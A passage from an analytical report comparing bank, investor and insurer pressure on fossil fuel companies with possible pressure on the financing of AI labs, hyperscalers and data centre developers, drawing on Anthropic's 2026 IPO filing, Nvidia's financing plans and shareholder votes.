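The count of 34 includes some narrow policies, such as bans on drilling in the Arctic. According to Banking on Climate Chaos, 12 of the 15 North American banks in the ranking have no effective oil and gas policy. At least 12 of the 65 banks changed their oil and gas policies in the year to June 2026, and eight of them weakened theirs. NatWest had required oil and gas clients to have a detailed plan for moving away from fossil fuels. It dropped this requirement around the time its client BP announced a return to its core oil and gas business.

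Most existing policies cover projects, but oil and gas companies raise little of their money through project finance. Capital & Main's *Banks Keep Financing Coal Despite Their Net-Zero Pledges Thanks to Massive Loophole* gives the split for 2016 to 2022 as 96% general corporate finance and 4% project finance. Project finance's share was 4.2% in 2025, so a decade of project bans has had no visible effect on the mix.

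The same gap weakened many coal policies. In 2022, despite its ban on financing new coal plants, JPMorgan helped provide a $5.4 billion credit facility to RWE, a German power company that was expanding an open-pit coal mine. Revenue thresholds partly closed the gap for coal, but a 30% threshold for oil and gas would exclude every oil major, and hardly any large bank is willing to lose them all as clients.

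A bank that refuses to lend to the East African Crude Oil Pipeline can still underwrite bonds for TotalEnergies, the French oil company behind it. TotalEnergies raised $16.9 billion in 2025, up 86% from 2024, and Banking on Climate Chaos attributes part of the increase to the pipeline. Bonds made up roughly 43% of the 65 banks' fossil fuel financing in 2025, a share calculated from the yearly changes that the coalition reports.

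### Venture Global

A company can rely on outside capital and still be hard to cut off. The American company Venture Global builds terminals that chill natural gas into a liquid for export by ship. Its 2025 profit of $2.26 billion was too small to fund the terminals, but it raised $32.9 billion from banks that year, more than any other fossil fuel company.

Banks competed to lend to Venture Global. In July 2025 the company closed a $15.1 billion loan for the first phase of CP2, a liquefied natural gas terminal in Louisiana. Banks had offered more than $34 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised the company. The lenders included Bank of America, Barclays and Germany's BayernLB (Gas Processing News, *Venture Global reaches final investment decision for CP2 LNG project*, 2025). In March 2026 the company raised $8.6 billion for the second phase, from offers of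 more than $19 billion (World Oil, *Venture Global secures $8.6 billion financing, takes FID on CP2 LNG*, 2026).

For each loan, banks offered more than twice the money the company needed. Even if banks offering 55% of the money had withdrawn, the rest could have provided the full amount. In the identity, *d* was high, but *r* would have stayed at 1 until *s* passed 0.55.

The lenders had good commercial reasons to want the business. Export terminals' customers typically commit for 15 to 20 years, which makes repayment more predictable. President Trump had lifted a moratorium on new export permits soon after taking office in January 2025. Shareholder campaigns had little chance of changing the company's plans, because its two founders own about 80% of the shares.

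Financing also grew for other gas companies. NextDecade, which is developing the Rio Grande terminal that the insurer Chubb dropped, raised $13.7 billion in 2025, up from about $1.5 billion in 2024. Financing for companies expanding pipelines, terminals and other gas and oil transport rose by 84%, to $255 billion. Some banks now also finance purchases of gas power plants that buyers want for AI data centres. Venture Global expects to become the world's largest gas exporter within a year and has begun offering off-grid gas power to data centres (Blum, 2026, *Venture Global plans to become the world’s largest gas exporter*).

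Bans on project finance usually miss most of the money, but they would cover the main loan for a gas terminal, because developers raise much of the construction cost that way. Bans at five banks would still be far too few to block a terminal. Campaigners would need bans at banks that together offer more than half of the money, and they have little influence over Chinese banks, which also lent to American LNG projects in 2025.

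### Whether costlier capital makes polluters dirtier

Suppose campaigners did manage to raise polluters' cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that this can make polluting companies dirtier. They call the response a company's impact elasticity:

**impact elasticity = change in environmental impact ÷ change in cost of capital**

The measure of environmental impact is greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output, and higher emissions count as a worse impact. A negative elasticity means that a company pollutes more per unit when capital becomes more expensive.

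A higher cost of capital can push a company towards dirtier production, because cleaner production usually costs more at the start and pays off later. Suppose a company can spend the same sum on patching up a dirty plant, which returns $110 million after one year, or on building a cleaner one, which returns $150 million after five. If its cost of capital is 5%, those returns are worth $105 million and $118 million today, so it builds the cleaner plant. At 10%, they are worth $100 million and $93 million, so it patches up the dirty one.

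Hartzmark and Shue give the example of Martin Marietta, an American supplier of building materials that emitted 5.1 million tonnes of carbon in 2021. Between 2016 and 2019 it invested in cleaner methods and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 to 0.77 tons. If a shortage of money made it reverse those gains, its emissions would rise by about a million tonnes a year, which is 30 times the total emissions of Travelers, an insurer that sustainable investors favour.

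The main tests in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) sorted American listed companies by emissions and examined how each group responded to changes in its cost of capital between 2002 and 2020. At the most polluting companies, a one-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per $1 million of sales. The cleanest companies showed no significant response.

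The increase of 6.2 tonnes is small, about 0.5% of the 1,309 tonnes that the typical polluter in Hartzmark and Shue's calculations emits per $1 million of sales. Its total emissions could still fall if it produced less, which depends on whether customers can switch. In one calculation, investors shun a whole industry whose customers have few alternatives, and total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. In another, they favour the cleaner companies within an industry, and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are under 0.2% of the polluter's emissions.

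This makes the argument stronger against oil campaigns than against coal campaigns. Electricity from a wind farm is a close substitute for electricity from a coal plant, so coal companies should lose more sales when their costs rise. Hartzmark and Shue also accept that total emissions fall once capital becomes expensive enough to shrink a company. Campaigners who want a coal mine to close have little reason to care about its emissions per tonne of coal.

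Other research disputes that a coal policy works like a general rise in the cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue assume that sustainable investors make all of a company's projects equally expensive to finance, including the clean ones. But *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) found that some of the largest energy companies and utilities had begun to use a lower cost of capital for their greener divisions. A bank that refuses loans for coal plants but offers them for wind farms encourages companies to make the same distinction. A separate objection is that if divestment barely changes the cost of capital, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, it can't do much harm either.

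The evidence from bank lending is mixed. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (2024), a newer version of Kacperczyk and Peydró's study of banks with climate commitments, reports that high-emission companies that had borrowed from these banks got less credit, invested less and shrank, but their later emissions did not fall. Because they shrank without cutting emissions, these companies probably became dirtier for their size, as Hartzmark and Shue would predict. Green and Vallee, however, found no significant change in emissions per unit of electricity at the coal plants they studied.

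Chang and Hong (2026) suggest in *Impact Trickles Down* that studies of individual companies miss part of the effect of investors leaving. In their model, the most productive polluters replace those investors by outbidding weaker companies for investors who care only about profit. The productive polluters carry on as before, and the effect falls on the weaker companies. Researchers who looked only at the productive polluters would conclude that the departures had achieved nothing. This is a theory, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect for coal or oil.

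### The energy shocks of 2022 and 2026

Energy prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but fossil fuel financing by the 65 largest banks fell by 11% that year and by another 10% in 2023. This does not necessarily mean that banks were less willing to lend, because high prices gave producers more cash and many had less need to borrow. Saudi Aramco, for example, raised $17.8 billion from banks in 2021 and $0.5 billion in 2023.

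Banks provided more financing to oil and gas companies that needed it. Vitol, an oil trader that has to pay more for each cargo when prices rise, increased its bank financing from $15.0 billion in 2021 to $28.2 billion in 2022. Venture Global's rose from $6.8 billion to $18.3 billion as Europe looked for gas from outside Russia.

The shock also helped coal companies for a while. Hallador Energy, which owns Indiana's second-largest coal producer, told regulators in December 2022 that it expected higher coal margins to pay for its investment and debt payments. In August 2023 PNC, a bank that had won praise for its policy on mountaintop removal, extended Hallador a $140 million credit facility. The price boom thus weakened the pressure on coal by reducing the company's need for loans and making it a safer borrower.

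The second shock began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply, and EU wholesale gas prices roughly doubled. Venture Global had about 30% of its 2026 cargoes free to sell at the new prices, and analysts expected its profit to rise to $3.3 billion.

Venture Global secured the loan for CP2's second phase about two weeks after the war began. Banks offered 2.2 times what it borrowed, almost the same ratio as in July 2025. The war therefore doesn't seem to have made banks much more willing to lend, though they had probably agreed most of the terms before it started. Full-year bank totals for 2026 are not yet available.

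Banking on Climate Chaos concludes from the two shocks that importing countries will turn to renewable energy because oil and gas have proved unreliable. It also warns that a heavily indebted exporter like Venture Global could struggle to repay its loans when prices fall. Both predictions may prove right over the life of a 20-year contract, but so far lenders have treated the shocks as evidence that gas from a politically friendly country is valuable.

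### Whether campaigners only hastened coal's decline

Sceptics say that banks stopped financing coal once doing so cost them little, and that campaigners took credit for a decline caused by cheap gas, wind and solar. The timing supports this view, since banks adopted most of their coal policies after the American coal company bankruptcies of 2015. They made few comparable promises about oil and gas, which were still profitable for them.

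In *Two Economies Collide*, written for the energy research institute IEEFA, Sanzillo, Cohn and Chung (2022) took the market argument further, writing that coal, oil and gas had all "lost their financial rationale" to cheaper competitors. Banks evidently disagreed about oil and gas, since their financing of fossil fuels rose again in 2024 and 2025.

Coal's decline alone doesn't explain why banks cut back. Green and Vallee found that banks with strict policies cut back more than other banks lending to the same company, and one bank unit gave protest as a reason for its coal restrictions. Campaigners probably influenced which banks left coal and how soon, making it harder for some coal companies to borrow than market conditions alone would have.

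The oil and gas record suggests that campaigners' influence over coal finance depended heavily on coal's weakness. The same organisations used petitions, rankings and shareholder votes against many of the same banks over oil and gas, but won mostly narrow project bans, which several banks have since withdrawn. When coal was profitable again in 2022 and 2023, some banks with climate commitments were still willing to lend to it.

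## Who finances AI labs and data centres

When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026, 22 banks and brokers handled the sale (Anthropic, 2026). They included JPMorgan, Bank of America, MUFG, Mizuho, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, the six banks that provided the most fossil fuel financing in 2025.

Anthropic is one of a handful of AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Labs need enormous computing power. They get much of it from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, or from developers that build data centres and rent them out. Labs, hyperscalers and developers each raise money differently.

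| Company | Main sources of money | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Sales, new shares, convertible notes | Staff and computing power |
| Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Profits from older businesses, bonds | Data centres, chips and stakes in labs |
| Data centre developers | Bank loans, private credit, bonds | Buildings, power supply and chips to rent out |

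### Anthropic's sales, losses and commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

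Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, if investors lend a company $1 billion that they can convert into 20 million shares worth $50 each, and the share price then doubles, the company owes them shares worth $2 billion. It records a $1 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Such charges made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

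The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic has used up very little money. He calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Customers' payments roughly covered its existing operations, and it needs outside money for its future plans.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone.

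At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Its public share sale raised another $91.6 billion before fees, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A private sale of non-voting shares at the same price added $26.0 billion. These sums total about $264 billion, nearly four times the commitments due in the first year but less than a third of its total commitments. Anthropic can therefore go some time without new investors, but it can't meet its later commitments unless its revenue keeps growing or it raises much more money.

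### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All seven sell chips, memory or cloud computing, so some of the $26.0 billion will probably come back to them as sales. Unlike a pension fund, a supplier can profit from the lab's orders even if the shares do badly, which gives it an additional reason to invest.

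Nvidia, which designs the chips that most labs use, has done the most to finance its own customers. It has committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in 2026, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026). It has also used its finances to help customers, most visibly ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, buy its products. Some investors worry that such circular deals inflate the demand for chips and the value of the companies involved.

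Hyperscalers have much more money of their own. The credit rating agency Moody's projected that six companies would spend $785 billion on capital investments in 2026. That is close to the $906 billion in financing that the 65 largest banks committed to fossil fuel companies in 2025, though spending and financing are different measures. Hyperscalers pay for data centres with profits from businesses such as advertising, software and online shopping, and they also sell bonds. These bonds are general corporate finance, so buyers have no say over which data centre the money builds. In this respect, a hyperscaler is more like ExxonMobil than a coal developer.

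### Who owes what in a data centre deal

Labs and developers without such profits rely on more complicated arrangements. One project under discussion is a $500 billion, 10-gigawatt data centre hub in Ohio, which a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank is developing. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee up to $250 billion to help OpenAI lease computing power there. Nvidia was also discussing whether to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the project.

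A simplified deal, a tenth of the size and with assumed terms, shows who would owe what. A developer spends $15 billion on land, a building and a power supply, using $3 billion of its own money and a $12 billion bank loan. A company set up only for this deal buys $35 billion of Nvidia chips. An investment firm puts $5 billion into that company, which raises the other $30 billion by selling bonds. Nvidia guarantees up to $7.5 billion of the bonds. A lab leases the building for 15 years and the chips for five, because chips go out of date much sooner than buildings.

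| Who pays | Who receives the money | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Developer | Rent for the building and power supply | $1.6 billion a year for 15 years |
| Lab | Chip-owning company | Rent for the chips | $8.5 billion a year for 5 years |
| Developer | Banks | $12 billion loan at 6% interest | About $1.2 billion a year for 15 years |
| Chip-owning company | Bond investors | $30 billion of bonds at 7% interest | About $7.3 billion a year for 5 years |
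| Nvidia | Bond investors | Guarantee, if the chip-owning company can't pay | Up to $7.5 billion in total |

The lab hasn't borrowed anything, but it has promised to pay $66.5 billion in rent. Leases like these make up a large part of Anthropic's commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's share prospectus listed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure.

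The banks and bond investors have lent to companies other than the lab, but they depend on the lab's rent. If the lab stops paying after two years, the chip-owning company still owes about $19.2 billion. If that company then finds another tenant for the chips at half the rent, the remaining three years of payments have a present value of about $11.2 billion, which is $8 billion short of the debt. Nvidia's guarantee covers $7.5 billion of the shortfall, so the bond investors lose about $500 million, and the investment firm that put in the first $5 billion gets nothing more.

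An owner could plausibly find a new tenant at half the rent if one lab fails because customers prefer its rivals. This is much less likely if demand for AI falls everywhere, because many owners would be trying to rent out chips at once. Nvidia would also be a less reliable guarantor, since its own sales would be falling.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia announced that six financial firms would help it raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Four of them, Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR, mainly invest in private companies, property, infrastructure and private credit. The other two are BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had approached only these six and none had refused.

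The plan would use deals similar to the one above. A person familiar with it told Brush and colleagues that special-purpose companies would issue bonds and take out private loans, borrowing tens of billions of dollars at a time against computing equipment that they would lease to Nvidia's customers. Huang wrote that Nvidia might support "up to 25% of an opportunity". For a project the size of the Ohio hub, that would be $125 billion, half the guarantee that Nvidia had reportedly been discussing for OpenAI a month earlier.

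The $500 billion is a target, and nobody has yet promised to lend it. NVIDIA (2026) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which depend on final contracts, and gives no deadline beyond "over time". Executives indicated that deals already in progress could count towards the total, so it is unclear how much of the money would be new.

If the plan works, Nvidia's customers will be able to borrow more cheaply. Felix Wang of Hedgeye, an investment research firm, said that Nvidia had in effect made its product cheaper without cutting its prices, and that demand for chips would become more sensitive to credit conditions. If interest rates rise, a lab that rents chips from a heavily indebted company will probably pay more when it signs its next lease, while a lab that buys chips with its own cash can ignore the rise.

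Outsiders may find it hard to identify the lenders behind these deals. Apollo and KKR both own insurers that sell retirement products, so retirement savers could be financing data centres without knowing it. Goldman plans to earn fees as the lead bank on the public bonds, and its asset management arm would distribute some of the debt to clients.

Banks that have lent to a developer directly can also pass the risk on. They can sell part of the loan, as three banks did with the Dakota Access Pipeline, or keep the loan and pay investors to cover the first losses. Either method lets a bank lend to more data centres without exceeding its own limit on risk from a single borrower or industry. The bank that arranged a loan may therefore bear little of the risk a year later, and the developer may not know who bears the rest.

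### Government money and Chinese labs

Some of the money comes from governments. MGX, a state-backed investment company in the United Arab Emirates, joined BlackRock and Microsoft in 2024 in what is now the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which finances data centres. But Stan reports that Saudi Arabia's planned data centres need more debt than the country's banks can supply, so Saudi developers will need foreign lenders or more state support.

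In China the government has a much larger role. Gul (2026), in *AI's future runs through credit desks*, contrasts American capital markets with Chinese state money. But Chinese labs also have private funding. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Alibaba funds its models with profits from online shopping and cloud computing. Two smaller labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

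### Who can tell a lab what to do

Most of Anthropic's financiers have little formal power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
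| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". At JPMorgan in 2020, a climate proposal came within half a percentage point of a majority. A similar proposal at Anthropic would fail if the founders voted their Class F share against it, even if every Class A shareholder supported it.

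The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A shareholders, who would decide the result. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That makes nearly 1.7 billion for the seven of them, compared with 1.1 billion sold to the public in November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but can do so without losing the Class F share, which disappears only if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

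The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees, who were the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and their backgrounds support this view. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. So the trust chooses most of the directors, but the founders will probably run the company for as long as enough of them stay and agree.

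Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, and the nonprofit foundation behind it can appoint and remove the company's directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, which seems doubtful because the power to appoint and remove directors is a more direct form of control than a duty to balance interests.

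Outside shareholders have little more power at the other large American labs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, whose AI division makes the chatbot Grok. Both companies have other businesses, so an investor who sold their shares over objections to AI would also give up a stake in web search or rockets.

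Big investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, but they keep buying shares in companies that have them. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. Founders of the most sought-after companies can demand the most control, so these averages don't show that weak shareholders make a company perform better. But they help to explain why investors paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic shares that carry almost no influence.

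## Whether pressure on AI's lenders, investors and insurers would work

Hardly anyone has campaigned against an AI lab's funders the way Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) looked for investor campaigns on catastrophic risks and found some on climate change and nuclear weapons, but none that proposed moving money to prevent dangerous AI systems. There still seems to be no sustained campaign asking banks, investors or insurers to drop a lab. BankTrack (2026) lists campaigns on coal, plastics and TotalEnergies, among others, but none on AI.

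AI safety groups have mostly chosen targets other than lenders, investors and insurers. In December 2025 PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, protested in Amsterdam. It urged the Dutch government and ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, to stop supplying companies trying to build superintelligence. Its British branch helped organise a march past OpenAI's offices in February 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the aim as building a civic movement that makes government action more likely to succeed.

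People worried about AI have argued online about whether to sell their AI shares. Supporters of selling say an unprofitable and unpopular industry is easier to regulate. Opponents reply that selling would barely affect the labs, and that fossil fuel divestment became practical only once solar power was cheap.

The closest thing to a campaign aimed at AI labs' investors concerns military AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* links 182 pension funds to 32 companies whose generative AI has current or possible military uses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Pension funds often invest through venture capital firms, which choose the companies, so a teachers' fund can own part of a lab without having picked it. The count measures how widely the stakes are spread, but not how much money the labs would lose if the funds withdrew.

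Bank of Washington, in Missouri, has faced a boycott call over a data centre. Protesters picketed the bank in May 2026 after its chief executive's family sold a farm for the site (Place, 2026, *Missouri bank faces call for boycott over data-center controversy*). They objected to the family's land sale, not the bank's lending.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders have more experience of pressing companies on AI, mainly at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The most popular proposal in 2026 was for a report on how data centres and AI would affect Amazon's emissions targets, and it won 18.4% support. Similar proposals won about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. According to Insurance Journal, all three companies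 said they already published relevant climate information.

Founders' extra votes lower the recorded support for shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that all holders of ten-vote shares followed the board's advice.

| Proposal at Alphabet in 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
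|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy governance | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

All of these proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. The privacy proposal had unusually prominent supporters, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a coalition of more than 40 investors. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted Alphabet to disclose more about the risks of governments using its cloud and AI services.

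Companies can now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. Amazon tried to exclude twelve in 2025, and four still reached a vote. In 2026, after SEC staff stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals, Amazon tried to exclude seven and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis. Three American pension funds have instead promised to oppose directors of companies with poor AI oversight, according to Responsible Investor's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings*. But at Alphabet, the founders' votes can decide who sits on the board.

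### How banks treat opposition to data centres

Residents have done much more than shareholders to obstruct the AI industry. They object to data centres' noise, appearance, water use and effect on power bills. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes opposition across party lines. Some climate organisers have joined them. Saul Levin, who worked for the Green New Deal Network until it closed at the end of 2025, started a group chat to help opponents organise, according to *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026).

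Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Fortune (2026). That total includes delayed projects, and a developer blocked at one site may build at another. Opposition also sometimes fails. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026), a Reuters report from 10 August, found that senior bankers were examining residents' concerns before lending and leaning towards states that welcome data centres. Karen Fang of Bank of America said she looked for permits and "community support from the people who are going to live around it". In a Law360 article republished by the law firm Duane Morris, the property lawyer Ammad Waheed called local opposition "a project delivery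 risk, and therefore it's a credit risk".

Banks usually start discussing a loan at least a year before construction, so they waste a great deal of work if the project fails to get its permits. A project that stops halfway is worse for them, because an unfinished building earns no rent to repay the loan.

But lenders can protect themselves without refusing to lend to the developer. Morgan Stanley and other firms arranged a $9.7 billion credit facility for CyrusOne, a data centre operator that faces opposition in Illinois. CyrusOne can use part of it for new construction only if all the permits and leases are in place. If residents block a permit, that money stays with the lenders, who can still finance CyrusOne's other sites.

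*How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres isn't slowing the biggest American banks' lending, but is making them rethink how they manage risk. A banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors were becoming comfortable with pricing in the risk of cancellation because they expected demand for computing power to stay high. Even Ken LaRoe, founder of the environmentally minded Climate First Bank, doesn't oppose data centres. He wants companies to build and finance them with more forethought, according to *Climate First's CEO on why he's not a data-center hater* (Crosman, 2026).

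Opponents can stop a project without putting pressure on banks. Prince William Digital Gateway, a planned data centre development in Virginia, faced strong local opposition and ended before its operator, QTS, had sought bank financing. Intelligize's *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build* points out that permits, grid connections and local politics can all hold up a well-funded project.

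These local campaigns may not help people who are worried about AI itself. A developer can answer complaints about power bills by building its own power station, or it can move to a state with fewer objectors. Either way, the lab that rents the data center can still train the same model.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI without pressure from a campaign. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day (2026). The insurer Berkley has its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute". By July more insurers were filing with state regulators to use three Verisk exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). One of these exclusions removes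 cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI.

Many businesses refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it's insured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares the problem with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, where the loss of war-risk cover in March 2026 helped keep ships away. If a hospital can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes, it may not buy the chatbot. Exclusions could thus reduce a lab's sales, leaving it less money for new models.

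An American coal mine needs liability insurance to keep its permit, but an AI lab can apparently keep operating with very little cover. According to Semafor, OpenAI had obtained at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than it might have to pay in lawsuits. Some labs have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to EconoFact. Investors' money can replace insurance as long as investors keep providing enough of it.

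The exclusions also apply only to harm caused by AI, so they needn't stop a data centre developer from insuring its building against fire. They may not last either, because EconoFact attributes insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents, which they need to estimate future claims. As the data improve, some insurers may decide that AI risks are worth insuring.

### AI and the conditions that mattered for coal

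Coal companies were vulnerable because they had several weaknesses at once. The AI industry has only some of these weaknesses, and they differ among labs, hyperscalers and developers.

| Condition | Coal companies | AI labs | Hyperscalers | Data centre developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside capital | Often high | High for future plans | Low in 2025, but rising | High |
| Few funders, hard to replace | Partly true outside China | No, suppliers and investors compete to fund them | No | Large banks lead, but private lenders can step in |
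| Falling profitability | Yes, in the United States after 2011 | No, sales are growing fast | No | Not yet, but overbuilding is a risk |
| Ready substitute | Gas, wind and solar power | Another lab's model | Another cloud company | Another developer or site |
| Clear target list | Global Coal Exit List | Few companies, but no agreed test | Few companies with many other businesses | Many companies and projects |
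| Public support for a campaign | Strong in many rich countries | Little sign of a campaign against funders | Some shareholder support | Strong local opposition |

Developers are most like coal companies because they borrow so much. Alphabet, by contrast, generated $164.7 billion of cash from its operations in 2025 and spent $91.4 billion on capital projects, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. It didn't need lenders to build anything. But its capital spending had nearly tripled in two years, so it may not always be able to pay for everything itself.

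A shortage of bank lending could make developers more vulnerable. EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks* warns that banks may be unable to keep up with demand, which would push more of the financing to private investors and could make projects more expensive. A developer that lost its bank might then struggle to find another, but private investors would already be lending to its competitors and could probably take over its loan too, as they did for Whitehaven.

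Profitability may be the biggest difference between coal and AI. Many banks gave up coal when it was already a poor business, whereas in February 2026 S&P Global described demand for data centre financing as "red-hot". A bank that refused to lend would give up some of its best opportunities. This could change if companies build too many data centres. GlobalCapital's *Bankers reassess funding AI and data centres amid building race* reports that some European bankers already worry about this. After a crash, banks would have commercial reasons to leave, and campaigners might influence which ones left first.

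A power company could replace coal with gas and sell the same electricity, but a business has no similar replacement for AI as a whole. It can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, so cutting off one lab's financing or insurance would send many of its customers to its rivals. That might be useful if the lab were unusually reckless, but it would do little to slow the industry.

An exclusion list for AI would also be hard to draw up. Urgewald can measure how much coal a company mines or burns, but a 30% threshold for AI revenue would treat a medical scanning company much like a lab training the most powerful models, and could miss a large cloud company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Kemp and colleagues rated AI only "mixed" for having an obvious villain, partly because the same companies do both dangerous research and safety research.

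### How much a withdrawal would cost

The leverage identity from the coal cases can show how a developer, a lab and a hyperscaler would respond. Suppose, for illustration, that funders who provide 30% of a company's outside capital refuse to continue (*s* = 0.3). Suppose also that the developer plans to spend $15 billion, 80% of it from outside (*d* = 0.8), and that the lab plans to spend $70 billion in a year, 40% of it from outside (*d* = 0.4). The hyperscaler's figures are Alphabet's for 2025, when its cash flow exceeded its capital spending (*d* = 0).

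| | Developer | Lab | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned spending | $15 billion | $70 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Outside capital withdrawn | $3.6 billion | $8.4 billion | None |
| Shortfall if others replace 90% (*r* = 0.9) | $360 million (2.4%) | $840 million (1.2%) | None |
| Shortfall if others replace 50% (*r* = 0.5) | $1.8 billion (12%) | $4.2 billion (6%) | None |

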